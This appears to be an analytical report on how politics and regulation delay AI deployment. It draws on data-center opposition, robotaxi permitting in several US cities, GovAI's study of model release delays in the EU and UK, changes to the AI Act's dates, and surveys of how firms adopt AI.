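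Developers are finding it harder to find places where no one opposes data centers. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii by the second quarter, and that similar campaigns have appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa. The Ohio bans also leave developers fewer towns to choose from, though the 21 measures affect a small part of a state that already has more than 200 data centers.

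Opposition could be reducing supply even while construction soars, because construction might have grown even more without it. The buildings started in October received their permits earlier, before many of the moratoria. The trackers count projects that stopped, but measuring the effect on supply would also require recording the capacity and opening date of each developer's next site. For now, it seems likely that most of the capacity from stopped projects moves elsewhere and opens late, and that the lasting loss is smaller than the cancellation figures suggest.

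### Robotaxis: permission place by place

Robotaxis need permission to drive in each place they serve, unlike data centers, which can serve customers thousands of miles away. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has had a working driverless service since 2020. Its history shows how long such a service can take to reach other cities, and how much of that time is due to politics.

Arizona was the first state to allow robotaxis. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey invited companies to test self-driving cars there, and in March 2018 he set out terms for cars without a human driver. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020.

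In California, the state Department of Motor Vehicles licenses robotaxis and the state Public Utilities Commission licenses their passenger service. San Francisco's transport agency and fire chief objected in 2023 that stalled robotaxis had blocked buses and fire engines, but the city had no power to keep the vehicles out. The commission postponed its vote from June, then voted three to one on August 10 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. In 2024 the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, backed a bill to give California cities more control over robotaxis, but its author withdrew it.

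In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars, so Austin's council could not have kept Waymo out. Supporters of federal preemption want to stop states from regulating AI in much the same way.

New York has been much slower to allow robotaxis. State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, with an exception for supervised tests. In August 2025, New York City's transport department let Waymo test up to eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had campaigned against the plan.

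In 2025, Waymo used human drivers to map streets in Boston. The Teamsters opposed the company at a city council hearing that July, and councillors then proposed requiring a human safety operator in every car, which would remove the main saving of a driverless taxi.

| Place | Driverless rides open to the general public | Gap after Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | October 2020 | – |
| San Francisco | June 2024 | 3.7 years |
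| Austin | March 2025 | 4.4 years |
| Boston | Not by the July 2025 hearing | More than 4.7 years |
| New York City | Not by February 2026, when Hochul withdrew her plan | More than 5.3 years |

These gaps overstate the political delay, most clearly in Austin, where Waymo opened seven and a half years after Texas took away cities' power to object. Waymo needed permission, but for most of that time it was held back by the need to improve its software, build a fleet and choose which markets to enter first.

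In San Francisco, the dispute probably delayed deployment by weeks or months, not years. The commission postponed its vote by about six weeks in the summer of 2023. After the vote, Waymo kept a waiting list for another ten months before opening the service to everyone. It may have kept the list partly out of caution after the city's objections, but the commission did not require it.

The delay caused by state law is harder to judge in New York. Waymo drove in Manhattan to map it as early as 2021 but did not seek a test permit there until 2025. It may have had other priorities, or it may have seen little point in preparing for a city where state law ruled out its product. If Waymo first became able to serve a dense city in June 2024, in San Francisco, then by February 2026 the law had delayed it in New York by at most about 20 months. Waymo still had to show that its cars could handle New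 York winters, so the delay may have been much shorter.

However, legislators had made New York's launch date much harder to predict. A forecaster in January 2026 would have had to consider both that Hochul's bill might pass that spring and that the law might not change for years. Waymo had a similar problem in Washington, D.C. It announced in March 2025 that it would carry passengers there in 2026, but local law still required a person behind the wheel, so the date depended on a law that the council had not yet written.

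### Whether safety evidence changed decisions

Waymo's supporters have unusually good evidence that its cars are safe. In a 2025 study in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo had an interest in the result, but it published the crash data so that others could check it.

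The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would have been expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance, and a total of zero or one for the cars would have been little evidence either way.

Critics had other evidence. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, and Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem. Such violations barely show up in injury statistics unless a child is hit. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were collecting children, but Waymo refused, and under the Texas law the district couldn't force it to stop.

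The decisions fit the local balance of power better than they fit the research. Arizona allowed driverless cars in 2018, before they could be compared with human drivers. When California's commission approved the San Francisco service in 2023, Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said the commission did not yet have the data to make that comparison. New York's legislators had far more data in 2026 and still would not support Hochul's limited proposal.

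That may be reasonable. A taxi driver who expects to lose his income will not change his mind because the car that replaces him is safer, and legislators may care more about protecting his livelihood than about reducing crashes. Better safety data should therefore speed up approval where regulators decide mainly on safety, as in California, but may help much less where the dispute is about jobs. A forecaster would need to know whether a city's dispute is about safety or jobs.

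A company may also stop offering a service that it has permission to run. Waymo began offering the public rides on highways in late 2025, but Planetizen reported in November 2026 that the company had taken its cars off highways.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Bad news about safety has had a much faster effect than good news. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the same permission as Waymo in August 2023. On October 2, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

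The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It found the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding information, because Cruise had not made clear to officials that one of them had dragged a pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, including in Arizona and Texas, where no regulator had ordered it to. It later resumed some driving with humans at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

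The rules for robotaxis in California were the same before and after the crash. Waymo kept its permits and opened to everyone in San Francisco eight months after Cruise's suspension. A general political reaction against robotaxis would probably have delayed both companies, so Cruise's delay was mostly due to what its car did and how the company reported the crash. The suspension does not fully explain what happened to Cruise, because General Motors was also losing billions of dollars on the business and cited the cost of expanding it.

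After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Governor Doug Ducey similarly suspended Uber's tests but let Waymo continue.

If a robotaxi company had a 10% chance each year of losing its permit, it would have a 41% chance of losing it at least once in five years. Two suspensions are too few to estimate the yearly risk, which has probably fallen as the cars have improved. A forecast for a single company should still be less certain than one for robotaxis in general, since passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo when Cruise stopped operating.

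### An input to all AI and a single use

A town that bans data centers keeps nearly all the benefits of AI and avoids the local downsides, because the ban's effect is spread across all AI users. Residents of Piqua, for example, can still use a chatbot that runs on computers in another state. A robotaxi ban affects only the place where it applies, and New Yorkers can't replace a local robotaxi service with one in Phoenix. Voters therefore have more reason to oppose a data center than a robotaxi service, which may help explain why the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures.

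Local decisions about data centers partly cancel out, because an approval in Georgia can offset a refusal in Ohio in the national supply of computing power. A forecast of that supply can therefore be fairly narrow unless states start to act together. The national total for robotaxis, however, is little help in predicting what will happen in any one city. A forecast that half of the twenty largest American cities will have driverless taxis by 2030 may be fairly safe even if nobody can say whether New York will be among them. Waymo's delay also differs by city, so anyone who uses it as a benchmark for other AI systems first has to choose a city.

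## Release records: AI models delayed in the EU and UK

Companies usually release a language model in dozens of countries at once, so a late release in one market is easy to notice. The best record of such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared when each reached the United States, the EU and Britain.

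### What the study counted

The study counts a release as delayed if it reached the EU or UK later than the US, and as withheld if it never arrived there. GovAI's summary of the study gives no minimum delay, so a wait of a week may count as much as one of a year. A minor update also counts as much as a flagship model.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
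| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model | 71 days (web app only) | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The study reports 68 cases, roughly the sum of 41 and 26, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both markets.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other factors such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. The summary gives no cause for the other three, so regulation's share is between 82% and 87%, depending on how many of those were regulatory.

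A larger problem is that the researchers may not have been able to identify the causes from outside the companies. Companies seldom publish their internal reasons, and one that is short of chips may find it convenient to blame a regulator. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says regulation was not necessarily the only cause. But even if a quarter of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would still account for 42 of the 68 cases, or 62%.

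Because Meta's rate is high, the averages may not represent the other companies well. If Meta had made a quarter of the releases, for example, it would account for about 24 of the 41 European cases, and the combined rate for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be about 6%. Developers outside these four could have different records.

The study measured when products became available, not whether anyone used them, although Euronews described it as showing that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". A ten-week delay may make no difference to a firm that takes two years to adopt a model.

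### Personal data in training and use

GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies train models on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Developers train models on billions of web pages and posts, which contain the names, opinions and sometimes health details of people who never agreed to have their data used this way.

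Most developers rely on a legal basis called "legitimate interests". They have to show that they need the data for a legitimate purpose and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. The GDPR predates chatbots, and its text does not settle how this test applies to them. A developer that guesses wrong risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue and cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. Developers therefore have much to gain by waiting for a clear answer.

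Images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text. GovAI's summary doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that photographs show faces, recordings contain voices, and live cameras capture passers-by who aren't users.

When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, Europeans could use the text-only versions, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that also read images. Two months earlier, Meta had told Axios that it would withhold such models because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta had been fighting European privacy regulators for years, so it had a motive to blame them. But if it had only wanted to make a political point, it would probably have withheld the text-only versions too.

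Press reports about unavailable products can make delays look more permanent than they are. In January 2025, a commentary in Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora among products held up by Europe's "stringent legal landscape". OpenAI released Sora in the EU and UK at the end of February, less than three months after its US launch.

GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law, including the EU's AI Act, had delayed a model. This was a weak test of the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study and nobody could yet enforce them.

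### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

In spring 2024, Europeans had to wait 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app. At the time, the model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. GovAI mentions no other case in which the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model.

European software developers got Opus on the same day as Americans through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. This was probably because of how the GDPR assigns responsibility. Anthropic is normally the "data controller" for its own app, meaning the party responsible for how personal data is used. When a French company builds a product on the API, that company is usually the controller, and Anthropic handles the data on its behalf. A French company could therefore offer its customers an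 assistant that ran on Opus before Anthropic could offer them its own app.

A delay of the same length would matter more now. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times after Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. If Europeans waited 71 days for a typical leader, another model would already have passed it. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the best score rises about 2.7 points in 71 days, more than the two-point gap between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

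That overstates the loss to most users, who can use the next-best model while they wait. In 2024 the next-best model was GPT-4, which had led for about a year.

### Similar laws in Britain and the EU

The EU's rate of delay was four percentage points higher than Britain's, a difference of about 15 releases, although the text of the law alone should have led to about the same rate in both. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

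Tough enforcement that companies expect reflects how strict regulation is, while slow clarification of the rules creates uncertainty. The study's totals combine both, so the four points do not measure uncertainty alone. They may also partly reflect the Digital Markets Act, which does not apply in Britain, and the EU's many languages.

Google released its chatbot Bard in the US and UK in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. English-speaking Ireland also had to wait, so language was not the obstacle. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. Google could therefore see that a European regulator might suddenly act against a chatbot after its launch.

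Meta's plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts comes closer to showing the effect of slow legal clarification alone. In June 2024, Meta paused the plan in both the EU and Britain after regulators objected. In September, it announced that it would resume in Britain. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, instead asked the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models. The board answered in December that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data, and Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead in the EU.

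Meta's pause lasted about three months in Britain and ten in the EU, although the two had almost the same statute. Meta also gave Europeans clearer notices and an easier way to object during that time, so not all of the extra seven months came from waiting for an answer. But Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it planned to release its image-reading models in Britain because it saw less regulatory uncertainty there, and it then acted in line with that statement, which makes it more credible.

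Brazil has a data protection law modelled on the GDPR, and its regulator also suspended Meta's use of people's data for training in 2024. It questioned Meta's legal basis and whether Brazilians could easily opt out. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) reports that Meta's assistant, Meta AI, nevertheless launched in Brazil that October while the regulator's inspection was still under way. The assistant launched in Britain the same month and in the EU in March 2025. A product can launch before a legal question is settled if the regulator allows it.

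### Why delays became rarer

Delays became less common over the eight years, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators may have clarified how data protection law applies, or that the companies may have grown from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

Chance could explain part of the result for 2026. The companies averaged about four releases a month over the whole period, which would make 20 in five months. If each release had an independent 11% chance of a delay in the EU, the probability of no delays would be about 10% with 20 releases and about 1% with 40. The true number of releases is probably above 20, because companies release models more often than they did in 2018.

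Regulators had changed how they interpreted the GDPR's main rules on training, although legislators had not changed the rules themselves. The companies and the market had also changed.

For Meta at least, clarification seems a better explanation than maturity. Its two European launches in spring 2025 came within months of the board's opinion, too soon for a company of its size to have changed much. If maturity were the main cause, companies with long experience of European law should also have had the fewest delays. Meta and Google had both employed large legal teams in Europe for years, yet Meta had the highest rate of the four and Google held back Bard.

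Company maturity is a more plausible explanation for delays at younger companies. Anthropic was three years old when it delayed Opus in the EU. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies often base their data-transfer statements on the GDPR, that several cite its individual articles, and that five name the data controller. Companies had to do that legal work before their products could go on sale, but the work is also easier once regulators have said what they expect.

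The regulators' guidance also came out over several years, so no single date separates the releases that came before it from those that came after. In April 2025, the European board published a report on privacy risks in language models, with practical guidance based on three cases, according to King & Spalding (2025). Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists a joint statement on AI models by Britain's data protection and competition authorities in the same month.

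The nine cases with other causes, spread over eight years, are too few to distinguish reliably between the explanations. Guidance from regulators should have reduced delays over personal data but not delays over languages or computing power, whereas companies getting better at international launches should have reduced all kinds of delay.

Competition probably also played a part, because a company loses more by waiting for a regulator if its model will be overtaken in seven weeks than if its model will lead for a year.

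Delays may have fallen because companies learned to handle regulation in general, in which case they should cope with the AI Act as well. But if delays fell because regulators answered questions about the GDPR, they could return when a new law raises new questions.

### The AI Act's changing dates

The AI Act applies in stages, and EU legislators changed several of the dates in July 2026. The table draws mainly on the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

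| Rules | Original date | Date now in law |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
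| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled one out. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A company that relied on Regnier's statement would by then have spent four months preparing for the original date.

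Williams (2025), in *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns*, reported criticism of the proposal from business leaders and technology experts, and concern about regulatory clarity.

The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. A company that follows official technical standards can presume that it complies with the AI Act, but most of those standards did not exist. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies in 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The Commission also had not settled which systems count as high-risk. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* noted that the Commission was collecting comments on its draft guidelines until June 23, 2026, less than six weeks before the rules were due to apply.

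Legislators then nearly ran out of time to postpone them. Negotiations between the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed on April 28 and 29, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). Kingsley Napley's *The EU AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the final text on June 29. The text entered into force on July 27 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

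For eight months, a company that sold hiring software in the EU faced two possible deadlines 16 months apart. If in May it had put the chance of a postponement at 80%, the expected delay would have been about 13 months, with a standard deviation of more than six. The company could have risked waiting for the postponement, or paid for compliance work that it would probably not need until the end of 2027.

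The final law sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it decided that standards and other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. That would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but they would have learned the starting date only shortly before it. Fixed dates avoid that problem, but companies may not trust them, because the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

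There is also still disagreement over what the rules should require. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the omnibus also simplified duties for smaller organisations and banned AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented. Neither change resolves Raposo's objection, so another attempt to amend or postpone the high-risk rules before December 2027 is quite possible.

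These rules mostly affect companies that build or use AI for particular purposes. A bank that postpones automated lending because of them can still get every new language model on its release date. Even a longer version of GovAI's dataset would therefore miss much of the AI Act's effect.

The EU has made less progress in changing the GDPR, the law that did delay models. A separate omnibus would amend it, partly to make it more workable for AI development. The Council had planned to vote on the omnibus on June 29, 2026, but dropped the vote two days earlier after Germany organised enough opposition to block it, according to iubenda's *AI Omnibus adopted*. In July, two Parliament committees published a draft report that supported simplification but also keeping strong privacy safeguards, as Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) describes. The changes might eventually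 make it easier to train models on personal data. Until legislators agree, developers have to plan for the possibility that new rules will replace the interpretations of the GDPR they have only recently learned.

### Releases since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, but they do not need the Commission's approval to release them. Shortly before that date, the Commission opened a channel for companies that build on these models to complain about missing information, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

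Compliance was far from complete when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed 39 public summaries of training data, some of them very hard to find, and found that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). During the year when the duties applied but were not enforced, companies had evidently released some models with unfinished paperwork. This may change after the first fine, but nobody outside the Commission can say when that will come.

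Meta's Muse Wonder, released on October 12, is an early example of a frontier model launched under the new powers. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The AI Act exempts genuinely open models from some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, training it probably took enough computation for the Act to presume such a risk. Publishing the weights may therefore affect Meta's legal duties less than Constantin suggests.

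The clearest new gap in Europe is Gemini Spark, a Google AI agent that can run errands on the web using a person's saved passwords and accounts. In July, Google expanded it to more than 160 countries. Google left out the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, Britain and Nigeria, and gave no reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). In September, European subscribers still could not get Spark, although they could use other new features in the same plans.

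The Digital Markets Act may explain why Google has excluded the EU from Spark's launch, as with Siri AI, because Google will soon have to let rival assistants on Android phones match its own there. But Google has also excluded Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the Act does not apply. The Act therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless Google treats Britain and Switzerland as part of one European launch and has some other reason for excluding Nigeria. Data protection law is another possible reason, since Spark acts inside people's private accounts.

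A count of model releases can miss such cases, because Europeans can use Gemini models in other Google products. GovAI's count also leaves out Siri AI, because Apple is not one of the four companies it covers. If the delays are moving from chatbots to agents, a record of model releases could show almost no delays even though Europeans lack the products that make the fullest use of those models.

American decisions now also determine when Europeans get some models. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may have become a greater barrier than European regulation, since the Commerce Department's June directive cut European users off from Anthropic's newest models. That month, OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to the United States (AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). The EU waited three months for Anthropic's most powerful model, longer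 than it had waited for Claude 3 Opus (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). A forecaster who looked only at European law would have had little reason to expect that delay.

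## Surveys and experiments: what firms and adopters say and do

Release records don't show what happens after a product goes on sale. Unsettled rules may matter more to buyers, such as hospitals and banks, which can often wait without losing much to a rival. Researchers have studied these organisations through experiments, collections of failed projects, interviews and business surveys. The evidence on how long adoption takes is fairly good, but little of it separates the effect of unsettled rules from the effect of strict ones.

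### An experiment on managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested how managers react to reading about AI regulation. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 American managers at healthcare, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a short text, then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4.

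The control group read about bias, safety and privacy with no mention of law. Each of the other managers read about one of four kinds of regulation.

| Regulation | What the managers read | Effect on planned processes |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | A bill in Congress would make firms disclose their AI systems and the systems' impacts | Fell by 0.55, or about 16% |
| Rules from the industry's own agency | Plans of the federal agency for medicines, road safety or consumer protection | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |
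| Existing law | Negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to AI | Fell by slightly more than under the general law |
| Data privacy law | California's privacy act would soon take effect | Fell significantly only after adjustment for differences between managers and firms |

A 16% fall is modest if the managers were only postponing adoption, because a firm adding AI to its processes at a steady pace would end the year about two months behind. But the question covered a single year, so the answers don't distinguish managers who meant to adopt AI in 2021 from those who had given up on it.

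The experiment also provides little evidence about uncertainty over when a law will start. The text about the general law gave 2020 as its starting date, although Congress had not passed the bill. Lee and colleagues fixed the date so that managers would not make different assumptions about it. The managers were therefore reacting mostly to what the law would require. To measure the effect of uncertainty, researchers would have to describe the same law to everyone and vary its chance of passing.

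The reminder about existing law comes closer to such a test because it described no new duty. Lee and colleagues think it deterred managers because they were unsure how courts would apply old laws to AI, but it may also have just reminded them of a cost they had overlooked. In either case, a settlement in Congress might remove less hesitation than its supporters expect, since a hospital would still not know how a court would treat a misdiagnosis made with AI.

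Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from a familiar agency deter adoption less than a broad law does. That is plausible, but the agency and broad-law messages differed in content as well as source. Managers in transport read that their agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to self-driving vehicles, which suggests lighter regulation. These managers made up less than a fifth of the sample, so this may explain only part of the difference.

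The effect on adoption was larger in firms with revenue below $10 million, and regulation reduced planned adoption in healthcare and retail but not in transport. Managers who read about the general law would put about three percentage points more of their AI budgets into strategy, mostly by spending less on training staff and buying AI products. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers, all four texts made managers attach more importance to safety. Some of the lost adoption may therefore have been in uses that needed more scrutiny.

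The managers in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* answered three years before ChatGPT's release. The journal version (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) came out in print only in 2024, so the results are easy to mistake for evidence about current AI. Adopting AI when the managers answered often meant hiring engineers to build a system, whereas now it can mean buying a subscription. A forecast for 2027 that uses the 16% figure should therefore include a wide margin of error.

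### Whether stated plans predict behaviour

Managers who say in a survey that they will adopt less AI may not change what they do. More recent experiments offer some evidence on this, although they gave firms information about AI's benefits or about competitors rather than about regulation.

In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff told randomly chosen German firms about AI's documented productivity gains and its use in their industry. A year later, the informed firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. Lee and colleagues included middle managers, many of whom presumably could not make such decisions alone, so their stated plans are probably a weaker guide to what their firms did.

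*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes a similar experiment with German tax advisers. Information about automation raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the vacancies they posted over the following months. Firms that change their minds about AI may not change their staffing until much later, if at all.

Firms also react to what they believe their competitors are doing. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a December 2025 survey, in which about 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI. Firms that learned about their competitors' past investments expected more adoption in future and planned to invest more themselves. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Innovation Race* that most of the roughly 3,000 Italian firms they studied underestimated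 their competitors' adoption.

If an unsettled rule makes a few prominent banks delay adopting AI, the delay could spread to other banks, even those the rule would never cover, because they would see less adoption around them and feel less pressure to hurry. Once the first banks adopted AI, the same process would speed up adoption by others. Forecasters who consider only each firm's own reasons for waiting would miss both effects.

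### Why organisations abandon AI systems

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studied AI systems that organisations dropped or never built, using cases from a public database of AI incidents and from its own survey of people who work on AI. The two sources gave very different pictures of how much the law mattered.

| Factor | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
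|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, staff or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 9 |
| Problems within the organisation | 10 | 9 |

A case can have several factors. The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some factors, including 38 legal cases instead of 37.

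The database consists of incidents that attracted public attention, and organisations had already deployed the system in 85% of the 91 cases. It therefore contains many systems that broke a law or angered the public, and few that failed quietly in development. The survey covers more of those quiet failures, but it includes only 12 abandoned systems, plus five that practitioners thought their organisations should have abandoned. If legal concerns affected a fifth of all such projects, a sample of 17 would still include at most one affected project about 12% of the time.

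Chappidi and Singh's legal category, with 37 cases, includes known privacy rules, copyright claims and systems that a law plainly forbids, as well as a lack of regulatory guidance. Legal uncertainty therefore contributed to at most about 40% of the cases in the database, and probably to far fewer.

Both sources are likely to miss firms that are waiting. A bank that puts off a project until the rules are clear has not abandoned it, and a manager who never proposes a risky project leaves no record. Chappidi and Singh also excluded many systems because their owners brought them back, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed. Some practitioners expected to revive their abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. Many of these cases should be treated as delays of unknown length in a deployment forecast.

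### Official approval and unofficial use

Interviews give a better sense of how approval and liability slow adoption inside an organisation. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of them were using AI tools without approval, and one interviewee put the share of employees doing so at 80% or 90%. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on.

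Australian law holds these organisations responsible for managing risks to essential services, so they approve new systems slowly. Interviewees also blamed five-year planning cycles and four-year regulatory cycles. An organisation that does not foresee a technology when it sets its budget may have to wait until the next cycle to fund it. If a useful tool appeared at a random point in a four-year cycle, the average wait would be two years.

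That wait can occur without any political conflict, and a forecaster could predict it by looking up the dates of the cycle. But if a dispute over AI rules left managers unsure for a few months what to put in the budget, they could miss the deadline, which could add four years to the wait.

Employees mostly didn't wait for approval before using ChatGPT and similar tools to draft reports, look up regulations and write code, and they often started before their employer had a policy. Delays in supplying approved tools therefore encouraged the use of unapproved ones, and many employees kept using these after their employer had bought an approved alternative, usually Microsoft Copilot. But no interviewee knew of staff secretly running AI agents or connecting AI to critical systems, so slow approval probably delays those uses much more than it delays chatbots.

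Professionals sometimes don't use the AI tools their organisation buys. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes the organisation's choice to provide a tool from the individual's choice to use it, drawing on interviews with 16 Americans in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, some of them researchers who work closely with practitioners. Legal, professional and political liability all affect the individual's choice, as does uncertainty about the consequences. One interviewee said that people can usually explain a human mistake, such as a colleague's carelessness, but find an algorithm's mistake harder to justify. A doctor who will have to defend a decision in court may therefore prefer to make it without AI, even if the hospital has bought a tool for it.

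A deployment date therefore depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. Suppose engineers at a water company started using ChatGPT on their own in 2023, the company bought an approved tool in 2026, and most engineers were using it weekly by 2028. Each of those years is a defensible deployment date. If a dispute over liability had delayed the purchase by two years, the full delay would appear in the company's official records but might not appear at all in a survey of its engineers.

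In business surveys, too, the extent of AI deployment depends on how it is measured. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

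### Extra years in healthcare

Regulatory approval might be expected to matter most in healthcare. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that diagnostic systems which match human accuracy in research often take another three to five years to reach widespread use. They attribute the delay to regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and training for doctors, but do not estimate how much each contributes. The three-to-five-year figure comes from a 2022 article, so it describes an earlier generation of AI.

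American approval records give a rough estimate of how much of the lag is regulatory review. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 882 AI devices by May 2024, 97% of them through the 510(k) route. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually requires less evidence than proving a new device safe and effective. FDA review under this route typically takes about half a year, which would be a sixth of a three-year lag or a tenth of a five-year one.

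| Part of the lag | Rough length | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review under 510(k) | About half a year | Questions from reviewers |
| Evidence, integration and training | About 2.5 to 4.5 years | Hospital budgets, records systems, staff and liability |

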